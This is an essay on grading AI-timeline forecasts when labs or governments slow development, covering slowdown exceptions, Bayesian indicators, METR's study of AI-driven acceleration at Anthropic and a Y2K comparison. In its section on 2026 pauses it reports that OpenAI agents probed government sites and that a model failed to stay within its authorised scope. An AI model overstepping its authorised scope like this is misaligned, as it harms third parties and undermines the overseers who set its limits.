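Forecasters can learn which model is doing better before the deadline. Suppose time horizons double every four months in 2027 under the fast model and every eight months under the slow one. By the end of June, they should have grown about 2.8-fold under the fast model and 1.7-fold under the slow one. Allowing for noise, assume the chance that horizons at least double by then is 90% under the fast model and 20% under the slow one. If they don't double, the Bayes factor is 80/10, or 8 to 1 in favor of the slow model, and the probability of the fast model falls from 50% to 11%.

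That is a bigger drop than the final miss causes by itself, and it comes six months sooner. It is also easier to interpret if someone imposes a slowdown in July, because the slowdown can't have affected earlier measurements (unless companies had held back in anticipation). The eventual miss should then lower confidence less than it otherwise would. Once horizons had fallen behind schedule, even the fast model would have implied a lower chance of reaching the milestone, so people would already have learned some of what the miss shows in June.

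The AI Futures Project's largest revisions in 2026 came from evidence of this kind. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On a steady trend with ten doublings to go, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 would bring the date forward by 15 months. But part of Kokotajlo's revision was a judgement rather than a measurement. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he also lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, which brings the date forward by about another six months at four months per doubling.

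METR's November report had a larger effect, moving the group to its forecast of 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, according to Lifland and colleagues. Zvi agreed that timelines should shorten but warned against overreacting, because data on past progress are noisy and small changes in acceleration can move the forecast date a lot. An indicator can therefore be good evidence for one model over another and still leave the date very uncertain.

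Outsiders also have to decide how far to trust the indicator. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but according to Mother Jones, the company redacted the most important evidence, on the grounds that it was proprietary and could help competitors. Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence, and of better quality. Outsiders can include such doubts in the calculation. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the June measurement of time horizons is no better than a coin toss. The chance of seeing no doubling is then 23% under the fast model and 70% under the slow one. The Bayes factor drops from 8 to 3, which makes the early warning exactly as strong as evidence as the final miss.

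At the deadline, it helps to look at what happened as well as whether the milestone arrived. Dorling points out that a failed prediction can raise confidence in a theory if what happened instead is easier to explain on that theory than on its rivals. His example is Marx correctly predicting an unlikely revolution but getting the date wrong. In the AI example, the fast model's 30% chance of a miss might be split into 25% for a near miss and 5% for a distant one, and the slow model's 90% into 10% and 80%. A near miss would then raise confidence in the fast model from 50% to 71%, and a distant one would lower it to 6%.

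This gives some support to experts who say they were almost right, but only if the milestone really was close. If every miss counts as a near miss, we learn only that the milestone didn't arrive, and confidence in the fast model returns to 25%.

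## Forecasts that hold only if nobody slows development

Forecasters can account for a possible slowdown by estimating how likely it is and moving their dates later. Or they can add a slowdown exception, stating that the forecast applies only if no slowdown happens. Then they don't have to predict what Congress or the Chinese government will do, which is sensible if they know much more about AI than about politics. But if a slowdown happens, nobody can grade the forecast.

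### How the wording changed

Before August 2026, members of the AI Futures Project weren't all forecasting the same thing. Lifland and colleagues admit that their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about it and some of them had assumed there would be none. It's therefore unclear what their older dates would have implied if a government had stepped in. Their forecasts are also harder to compare over time, because an author who stopped allowing for slowdowns in August would have got an earlier date without learning anything new about AI.

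Lifland and colleagues decided that from then on they would forecast what happens if things go "as fast as is technically feasible". They thought this would be more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. Taken literally, the condition is very demanding. Two days after they published it, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, so a strict reader could say that the condition had already failed and that nobody could ever test the August forecasts. Lifland and colleagues probably didn't mean it that strictly, since the example they gave was government intervention.

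In November Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" instead. This is an improvement, because the forecast can be wrong in more situations. A short pause doesn't void it, and neither does a financial crash or a war, since neither would be meant to slow AI down. If China blockaded Taiwan in 2027 and cut off the supply of advanced chips, the August forecasts would arguably be void, but the November forecast would miss. The difficulty now is deciding what counts as "substantial" and "deliberate".

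An exception for slowdowns also matters more the further ahead a forecast reaches. In August, Lifland gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by October 2070. Even if the chance of a substantial slowdown were only 10% a year, the chance of getting from 2026 to 2070 without one would be about 1%, so the far end of his distribution is close to untestable. At the same yearly risk, a forecast for 2027 alone would have a 90% chance of being properly tested.

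The forecasting company FutureSearch, which contributed to the timelines forecast published with *AI 2027*, allowed for obstacles to development. Its date for superhuman coders (AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can, but faster and more cheaply) was 2032. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, this was later than the *AI 2027* team's date because FutureSearch expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow development. In April 2026 it moved its date to 2031. All three obstacles still seemed real to FutureSearch, but in the update it questions whether they would slow development that much.

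FutureSearch's forecast already allowed for government action, so a delay caused by a government wouldn't fairly excuse a miss. That makes the forecast easier to grade but harder to learn from. If a ban delayed superhuman coders until 2031, FutureSearch would have the right date but might still have been quite wrong about the research bottlenecks. The gap between its dates and the AI Futures Project's is also hard to interpret, because some of it may come from a disagreement about politics or from the two groups answering different questions.

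### Why surprises tend to cause delay

Even a forecaster who has excluded deliberate slowdowns has to allow for other events that could delay AI. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay by one member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who doesn't speak for the rest, lists several, including tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan and strict regulation. Some surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, would speed AI up, but a milestone that is a year away can arrive at most a year early, while delays can be longer.

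This argument requires bad surprises to be larger than good ones, but not more common. Suppose a milestone needs three stages, one after another. Each will most likely take four months, but has a one-in-four chance of taking only two months and a one-in-four chance of taking twelve. Someone who adds up the most likely times will predict a year, but the chance of finishing within a year is only 42%, and the median is 18 months. For this reason, a scenario like *AI 2027*, which picks the most plausible next step each time, will usually be too fast.

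The argument is weaker against forecasts that extend a trend, since the trend already includes a normal amount of bad luck. The trend in AI progress since 2019 includes the effects of a pandemic, a chip shortage and American export controls. Surprises also don't always cause delay. In August, Lifland said he was glad he had once moved his median for superhuman coders to 2030, later than his model's date of December 2028, to allow for unknown problems. Three months later he was forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which would make even the model's date look too late.

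Regulation is the only event on MIRI's list that clearly falls under the November exception. Tariffs are deliberate, but they are usually meant to protect trade. If tariffs delay AI by six months, the forecasters should accept a miss and say they underestimated that risk.

### Did anyone slow AI down in 2026?

Several companies held back some of their AI work in the second half of 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it was preparing to deploy, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

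By 25 September OpenAI had gone further, saying it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

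On 30 November, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage where Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

| Measure | When | Duration | Who decided |
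|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | Company |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Some weeks | Company |
| Anthropic paused riskier training environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks | Company |
| OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | By 25 September | Open-ended | Company |
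| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Indefinite | Company |
| White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | 29 September | No pause | President and six companies, voluntarily |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | November to January | At least six weeks | Company |

The White House accord is the only entry that involves a government, and it didn't require anyone to stop or slow down. In August, Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that there were no formal agreements to pause, though the White House planned to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. In September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, but this doesn't show that they slowed down.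 The government's harshest act against an AI company was not an attempt to slow AI. In February, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of its terms, and a judge later blocked the designation, according to FutureSearch.

Some of the company decisions also affect these forecasts less than they seem to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI in AI research, from delays in releasing finished models. Only limits on inputs slow the growth of capability. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a release delay, and a Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company has one, even if the company doesn't sell it.

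The forecasters also knew about nearly all of this when they published on 10 November. Even Anthropic's delay was public by then. The company had disclosed a delay of more than a month on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The pauses of 2026 therefore can't excuse a miss in 2027, unless one of them lasts much longer than people expected.

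OpenAI's September pause is the most plausible candidate for a substantial slowdown because it covered so much, but it's hard to tell how long it lasted. The Random Archivist's *2027*, a personal newsletter and not a strong source, reports that OpenAI published a system card for a newer model, Astra 6.2, on 17 November. A system card describes a company's safety tests of a model, so if the report is right, OpenAI had presumably resumed testing within eight weeks.

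UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend its pause if it isn't satisfied with its security by January, and that smaller-scale research has continued in the meantime. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true, but a pause by one company delays the first Superhuman AI Researcher only if that company would have built it first. If Anthropic would have built one in September 2027 and OpenAI in October, a three-month pause at Anthropic would delay the milestone by only one month.

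Lifland had a much larger slowdown in mind. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he called the essay a step in the right direction but said that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He was discussing what would make AI safe. A slowdown far too short for that could still be substantial for a forecast, because it could move a milestone from December 2027 to February 2028. Six weeks is about a tenth of the time between the November forecast and the end of 2027.

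It would be hard to argue that a substantial deliberate slowdown had happened by early December 2026. Harder cases may come in 2027. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. If Congress passed such a law, the forecasters and their critics could easily disagree about whether the forecast still applied.

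### When a miss is the goal

The AI Futures Project would welcome a slowdown. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes the American and Chinese governments acting together to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. By contrast, Kokotajlo and colleagues meant *AI 2027* to be accurate and said explicitly that it wasn't a recommendation.

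If governments followed Plan A, superintelligence wouldn't arrive in 2030. The forecasters would welcome that, but nobody would find out whether it would have arrived in 2030 without the plan.

It is not dishonest to make a forecast in the hope of preventing what it predicts. A doctor does the same when telling a patient to expect a heart attack unless he changes his diet. We trust the doctor because of what happened to other patients who ignored the advice, but if AI development is restricted, we can't observe how it would have gone without restrictions. The next best evidence would be accurate forecasts of progress up to the day the restrictions began. The forecasters could also predict how fast AI should improve under the restrictions. Since August, Lifland and colleagues' model has simulated the training of the leading company's AI, which they say allows them to predict the effect of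 policies that reduce computing power.

### Writing an exception that someone can grade

A forecaster could avoid most of these arguments by defining the exception beforehand. Here is an invented version for the 2027 forecast:

> The forecast is void if governments or companies cite safety or security as a reason to restrict at least two of the three leading developers for a total of 90 days or more in 2027, before a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. A restriction counts if it cuts a developer's training compute to less than half its late-2026 level, or stops the developer from using its newest model for AI research. Delays to product releases don't count.

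The exact figure of 90 days is somewhat arbitrary, but a threshold of about that length is reasonable because the group's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and a delay of a few weeks would be small compared with that uncertainty. The threshold also excludes a ban that comes too late to explain much, since a restriction that starts after 3 October can't reach 90 days by the end of the year.

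Under this wording, Anthropic's six-week delay wouldn't void the forecast, even if all of it fell in 2027. Amodei's proposed law would void it once two of the leading developers had each completed one 90-day wait or two 60-day waits. The wording doesn't depend on what a company had planned, because outsiders can't check that. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the day pretraining begins. Its writer still accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

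A fixed threshold works badly in some cases. If restrictions last 89 days and the milestone arrives in January 2028, the forecast has missed, but one more day of restrictions would have made it void. The forecaster could instead promise to extend the deadline by one day for each day of restrictions. People could then grade the forecast even after a slowdown, though the extension would be too generous if progress continued at nearly full speed during the restrictions.

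Somebody other than the forecasters has to decide whether the threshold was met. The forecasters could choose one member of a three-person panel, a sceptic could choose another, and those two could choose the third. The main practical obstacle is getting the panel the information it would need from inside the companies. Amodei has proposed giving independent assessors the same access as employees, which might help.

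The panel should rule on each measure within a month or so after it reaches the threshold, because once the deadline has passed, everybody knows which ruling would help them. An early ruling also makes it risky to claim the exception, since a forecaster who asks in June 2027 for a ruling that voids the forecast gives up the credit if the milestone arrives in October.

The forecaster should also publish some numbers that people can check before any slowdown begins. Kokotajlo's August guesses, for example, imply that AI will be making programmers about five times as fast by mid-June 2027. Such numbers test only part of a forecaster's view. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected very capable AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on a hard mathematics benchmark. But it noted that someone could expect fast progress on benchmarks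 and still think very capable AI is far off.

Finally, the forecaster can give an unconditional probability alongside the conditional one. Lifland and colleagues think the conditional forecast is more informative, and for understanding AI they're probably right. But someone deciding whether to train for a new career or build a power station needs a forecast that accounts for possible slowdowns. Publishing both also shows how likely the forecaster thought a slowdown was, which limits how far a suspected slowdown can excuse a miss. A forecaster who doesn't feel qualified to estimate that likelihood could use an estimate from a prediction market.

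### The four possible outcomes for 2027

If a panel can decide whether a substantial slowdown happened, the November forecast has four possible outcomes.

| | A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 | None arrives in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| **No substantial deliberate slowdown** | The forecast was right, which supports the models behind it over slower ones | The forecast missed, which counts against the models behind it |
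| **Substantial deliberate slowdown** | The forecast is void, but progress was at least as fast as the forecasters expected, or the slowdown didn't work | The forecast is void, and only earlier indicators can show whether it was on track |

A forecast could succeed even if parts of the models were wrong. In November, Lifland and colleagues also made a simple extrapolation, which assumes that progress continues at its recent pace with no further boost from automation. It gave July or September 2027. The version of their main model that matched METR's estimate includes that boost and gave February. If the milestone arrived in the autumn, the simple extrapolation would have been more accurate, and we would still have reason to doubt that AI will speed up its own development during 2027.

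The miss in the top right is the only outcome that clearly counts against the forecasters. In the bottom left, they could reasonably say that if the milestone arrived despite a slowdown, it would have arrived without one. But if they take credit for those arrivals and discard the misses in the bottom right, their record will look better than it should. Suppose a forecaster makes many predictions, each with a 40% chance of a slowdown, a 50% chance of coming true without one and a 20% chance with one. If the forecaster counts only the predictions where no slowdown happened, 50% will be correct. If the forecaster also counts the arrivals during slowdowns, but not the misses, the share rises to 56%.

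### Bets and registered predictions

Critics can make the same kind of commitment. Lunt published *My AI Predictions for 2027* in 2025 after realising that being right wouldn't count unless he had registered his predictions publicly. He predicted that by the end of 2027 AI wouldn't have fully automated AI research or started to outperform most AI researchers or coders, and that people would broadly acknowledge that large language models were plateauing. He thinks these models are good at recall and step-by-step reasoning but bad at making the unexpected connections that produce scientific breakthroughs.

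On slowdowns, Lunt took a bigger risk than the people he was criticising. He didn't include a slowdown exception, and he also predicted that no government oversight committee with real power to pause or slow AI would be discussing whether to do so. He is therefore entirely right only in the top-right outcome of the table above. If such a committee slowed AI in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared, the AI Futures Project's forecast would be void, but Lunt would be right about the milestone and wrong about the committee.

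Some of his predictions are also vague, such as that nothing particularly scary will happen, and he didn't attach probabilities to them. When Kokotajlo asked for his 50% date for superhuman coders, he said 2050 but called the figure essentially worthless. Some of the predictions already look doubtful. For example, he expected that AI would not be meaningfully improving itself, but METR estimates that AI has caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace.

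When Lunt published the list, Lifland replied that in the median case he agreed with most of it, since *AI 2027* was faster than he expected. Because they agreed, the predictions coming true would have done little to show which of them understood AI better. Now that Lifland expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, he and Lunt disagree sharply about some of the same predictions. This is a good reason to register predictions even when nobody disagrees with them much.

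Betting gives people a reason to define terms that they could leave vague for years in an argument. In one discussion on Astral Codex Ten, readers negotiated a bet on the claim that AI had a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. One reader would adjust the payout only if they clearly defined "knowledge work" and counted new jobs created by 2030.

Money works less well as a stake for the most dramatic predictions. Someone in the same discussion also remarked that $1,000 might be worth less than ten bottlecaps by the time the bet paid out. The sceptic can get round this by paying first, with the believer repaying a larger sum later if the world is still recognisable. A slowdown exception is easy to include, since the believer can return the stake if the judge rules that a slowdown happened. The sceptic should ask for better odds in exchange, because the exception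 voids the bet in some cases where the sceptic would have won.

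## Testing the claim that a policy caused the delay

Suppose a panel rules that a substantial slowdown took place in 2027, and a milestone forecast for the end of that year arrives in June 2029. The forecaster blames the slowdown for all 18 months of the delay. The ruling alone isn't enough to show that this is right, because the policy may have caused only part of the delay, or none of it. Testing the claim requires estimating when the milestone would have arrived without the policy.

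It is tempting to answer with the original forecast, but that assumes the model was right, which is exactly what the miss put in doubt. The lateness has two parts:

lateness = delay caused by the policy + error in the forecast

If the policy delayed AI by five months, the forecast would still have been 13 months too early without the policy. If the delay was instead 24 months, the milestone would otherwise have arrived in June 2027, and the model underestimated the pace of progress.

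### Why nobody can observe the answer

Forecasters can't test an AI policy the way medical researchers test a drug, by giving it to half the patients and comparing the two groups. There is only one world to observe, with the policy or without it. Rival companies don't make a good comparison group either, because only a few are near the front and they affect each other. If a law stops one of them, its rivals may hire its researchers and rent its idle chips, or they may relax because they have less competition. Either way, their progress no longer shows what would have happened without the law.

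Industry-wide figures can mislead too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies he counted grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. An industry's growth could similarly appear to slow, with no policy involved, if its fastest-growing company ran into trouble of its own.

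Outsiders may not know how fast a company was moving before the policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the company's public August report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anyone who used the public report as a baseline would have assumed too slow a pace and so underestimated the effect of any later policy.

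The timing of a policy can also make it seem to have caused a delay. Governments are most likely to restrict AI just after a burst of alarming progress, and bursts tend to end on their own. Suppose time horizons normally double every five months, but double in three during one exceptional period. A government then passes a law that has no effect, and the doubling time returns to five months. Someone who compares the periods just before and just after the law will wrongly conclude that it cut the pace of progress by 40%.

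### What outsiders can check

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If progress had already slipped behind the forecast before the policy began, the policy can't explain that part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data, compared how well each predicted data left out of the fitting, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. The same method could test for a slowdown by comparing a steady trend with one that bends when the policy starts and one that bends at whatever date fits best. If the best-fitting bend came four months before the policy, that would be evidence against the forecaster's explanation.

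This check can go wrong when companies know a policy is coming. If they rush to finish their biggest training runs before a limit takes effect, progress will look unusually fast beforehand and unusually slow afterwards, even if the limit makes little difference overall.

It also matters whether the policy changed anything that developers use, such as chips, staff or their newest models. A limit on computing power that is higher than any company's actual use has no direct effect. Even a limit that bites may slow progress less than one would expect, because a company can drop its least promising experiments first. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

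software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

R&D compute here is the computing power researchers use to test ideas. Halving it multiplies the rate of software progress by 0.5^0.45, or about 0.73, which is a 27% slowdown. The exponents are uncertain, but a forecaster who claims that halving R&D compute halved the rate of progress needs to explain why experiments matter more than an exponent of 0.45 implies.

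Forecasters can also compare the companies and countries that the policy covered with those it didn't. If American and Chinese developers both doubled their time horizons every four months before an American law, and afterwards the Americans took six months while the Chinese still took four, that is good evidence that the law had an effect. If both slowed to six, a shared cause such as a shortage of training data becomes more likely. The law could still be responsible, though, because Chinese developers learn from American models, and a slowdown in America could reach them a few months later. The comparison would then understate the law's effect. It would overstate the effect if the Chinese companies gained chips or staff from the Americans.

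### Whether the effect is large enough

A policy may pass all of these checks and still be too small to explain the delay. If every leading developer stopped completely for two weeks and a milestone arrived 18 months (about 78 weeks) late, the stop would explain 2 of those 78 weeks, or 2.6% of the delay.

That calculation assumes that everyone resumes where they left off and at their old speed. It holds even if progress was accelerating, because a complete stop delays all later progress by two weeks. The delay would be shorter if useful work, such as building data centres, continued during the stop, and longer if key staff left. But for the stop to explain all 18 months, each week of it would have to cause 39 weeks of delay, and the forecaster should be able to say how.

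A mild restriction that lasts for years can delay a milestone more than a complete stop that lasts for days. Suppose AI has to double its capability five more times to reach the milestone, and each doubling takes four months. AI will reach the milestone in 20 months. If a policy lengthens each doubling to five months, AI will reach it in 25.

This assumes that the policy starts at once and lasts until the milestone arrives, that five doublings are enough, and that each would have taken the same time without the policy. Changing some of these assumptions changes the answer considerably. If the policy ended after a year, 2.4 doublings would have happened by then and the other 2.6 would take 10.4 months, so the delay would be about two and a half months instead of five. If ten doublings remained and the policy lasted throughout, the delay would be ten months.

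For the same policy to explain an 18-month delay, it would have to lengthen the doubling time to 7.6 months. Capability would then grow about threefold in the first year, compared with eightfold without the policy, so people can check the explanation long before the milestone arrives. If capability grew fivefold, roughly a five-month doubling time, the policy could account for about five months of the delay, leaving 13 unexplained.

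### METR's study of Anthropic

It is hard to say why AI progress changed speed, even with a lot of inside information. METR tried to explain an acceleration in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, how much of the speedup was due to AI, and whether anything would soon hinder progress.

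They had unusually good access. According to the list thezvi quotes, they had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known site, METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

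METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

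METR's researchers weren't looking for this result, which counts in the study's favour. They had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

To explain the acceleration, METR had to consider what else had changed. One obvious possible cause was training compute, which Anthropic had been using more and more of. Steady growth in compute helps explain steady progress, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up too. METR had Anthropic's internal figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

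METR then guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but described this estimate as very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. That fits an earlier statement by Anthropic, quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, about the jump in capability that came with its Mythos Preview model. Based on interviews, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but said this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

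Employees gave far higher figures. In informal polls on Slack, they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's. Under Greenblatt's formula, 12 times as much research labour with the same R&D compute would make software progress only about four times as fast, which is still twice what METR found. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size and framing, among other things.

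Tadepalli disputes the 80%. He argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that this extra compute accounts for some of the acceleration. If labour and R&D compute both rose to 1.9 times what they would otherwise have been, Greenblatt's formula would give an acceleration of 1.9. The extra labour alone would give 1.42, so it would account for a little under half of the gain. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below 50%.

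Tadepalli's argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and he would need the company's figures to show that it actually did so. He and METR may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because of AI, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, so it seems fair to credit AI with both. But to find out what a limit on R&D compute would do, it makes more sense to separate the two, as Tadepalli does.

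Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The public has to rely on METR's judgement, but METR's researchers, who saw the evidence, disagreed about what it meant.

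### Could the same method measure a delay?

A study like METR's could examine a slowdown, with the big advantage over outside research that it could use a company's internal forecasts. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. If a company had forecast its autumn model's score in March, and a policy took effect in April, the March forecast would be a fairly good guide to what would have happened without the policy. It would be better evidence than an outside forecaster's model, because the company knew its own plans. Companies can be too optimistic, so investigators would also need to know how accurate earlier forecasts of this kind had been.

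Anyone testing whether a policy caused the delay would have to date each model by when the company finished training it. If they used release dates, a company that held back a finished model for three months would seem to have reached that level of capability three months later than it did.

Suppose a future law forbids companies to use AI in AI research, and a forecaster wants to know how much delay to attribute to it. METR's figures allow a rough estimate. In the earlier example, AI needed five more doublings of four months each to reach the milestone. The table shows how much later the milestone would arrive if the law removed AI's whole contribution from the first day until the milestone, and the rest of the progress continued at a steady rate.

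| Current speed compared with the historical rate | AI's share of the acceleration | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 80% | 5 months |
| 1.9 times | 50% | 6 months |
| 1.9 times | 80% | 12 months |
| 3 times | 80% | 23 months |

In the third row, for example, progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate, and AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the speed falls to 1.18 times the old rate, each doubling takes 6.4 months, and the milestone takes 32 months instead of 20.

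METR said it would not be surprised by either 1.3 or 3. A forecaster could therefore accept everything METR found and blame the law for anything from a small part of an 18-month delay to more than the whole of it. Tadepalli's objection by itself halves the delay in the central case. So even a study as thorough as METR's could leave a forecaster a lot of room to choose a convenient answer, unless the forecaster had committed to a row beforehand.

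Anything as small as the pauses of 2026 would be even harder to detect. If Anthropic had stopped all research for three weeks of the year that METR measured, it would have had to run at just over 2.0 times the old rate in the other 49 weeks to average 1.9. The difference between 1.9 and 2.0 is tiny next to an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By contrast, a slowdown that halved the company's speed for six months would have lowered the year's average from 1.9 to about 1.4, and METR would have had some chance of noticing.

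The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models: one in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. The company's late-summer pause in its riskier training environments didn't stop it from completing two models around that time or having one of its fastest years.

This doesn't prove that the pause had no effect. Anthropic might have moved even faster without it, and the models may have been mostly complete before it began. But a forecaster who blames a later miss on Anthropic's summer pause would have to explain how the pause caused the miss without visibly slowing the company's progress. METR's study covered only Anthropic, so it doesn't apply to OpenAI's broader pause in September.

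METR's work may also help to rule out one rival explanation in 2027. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. If progress slowed sharply just after a new law, that finding would make the law only somewhat more likely to be the cause, because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it wasn't confident in its final view.

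Investigators would also need to consider who gains from the answer. A company that opposes a law has a reason to say that the law delayed it by a year, and a company that volunteered for a pause has a reason to overstate what it gave up. If the company can also redact the report, readers should want to know whether it removed evidence against its account.

### When a warning prevents what it predicts

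A forecaster whose warning helped to bring about a slowdown can claim that the miss was a success. People made a similar claim about the year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that this could disrupt services such as banks and power stations, and governments and companies began repairing their systems. The US Commerce Department estimated American spending at about $100 billion. Very little went wrong when the date arrived.

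Either the Y2K repairs worked or the danger had been smaller than people feared. Countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea had reputedly prepared much less than the United States or Britain, but they didn't suffer serious disruption either. Many small businesses in the well-prepared countries had also done little. The economist John Quiggin cited such cases in arguing that much of the spending had been unnecessary.

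This is good evidence against the most alarming predictions. If every unprepared country had been heading for collapse, at least one should have collapsed. It is weaker evidence of what the repairs achieved, because some countries had more vulnerable systems than others. If one country repairs 95% of its 1,000 vulnerable systems and another repairs half of its 100, each will have 50 failures. The equal totals make the first country's effort look wasted, although it prevented 950 failures and the second country's prevented 50.

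Less prepared countries could also use corrected software that suppliers had developed for customers elsewhere, and where people still did much of the work by hand, work could continue while somebody fixed the computer. A fair comparison would need failure counts per vulnerable system from organisations that used similar software and differed mainly in how much of it they had repaired. Small businesses come closer to this than whole countries, but their systems were usually simpler than a bank's.

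Engineers could test repairs more directly by setting the clock forward to January 2000 on a copy of the unrepaired program. If the copy failed and the repaired version didn't, they knew that the repair had prevented a failure. Some missed faults did cause harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer got the ages of pregnant women wrong, and more than 150 of them received incorrect results from screening for Down's syndrome. This evidence shows that the fault was real and that particular repairs worked, but not that the whole $100 billion was worth spending or that the economy would have broken down without it.

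Someone who says that a warning prevented an AI milestone has more to prove. They have to show that the warning changed people's decisions and that those decisions slowed development enough to matter. METR's researchers were at Anthropic when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, and their estimate for October was still about twice the old rate. Other leading companies had endorsed his warning by then, but it would have been hard to argue that the warning had slowed Anthropic much.

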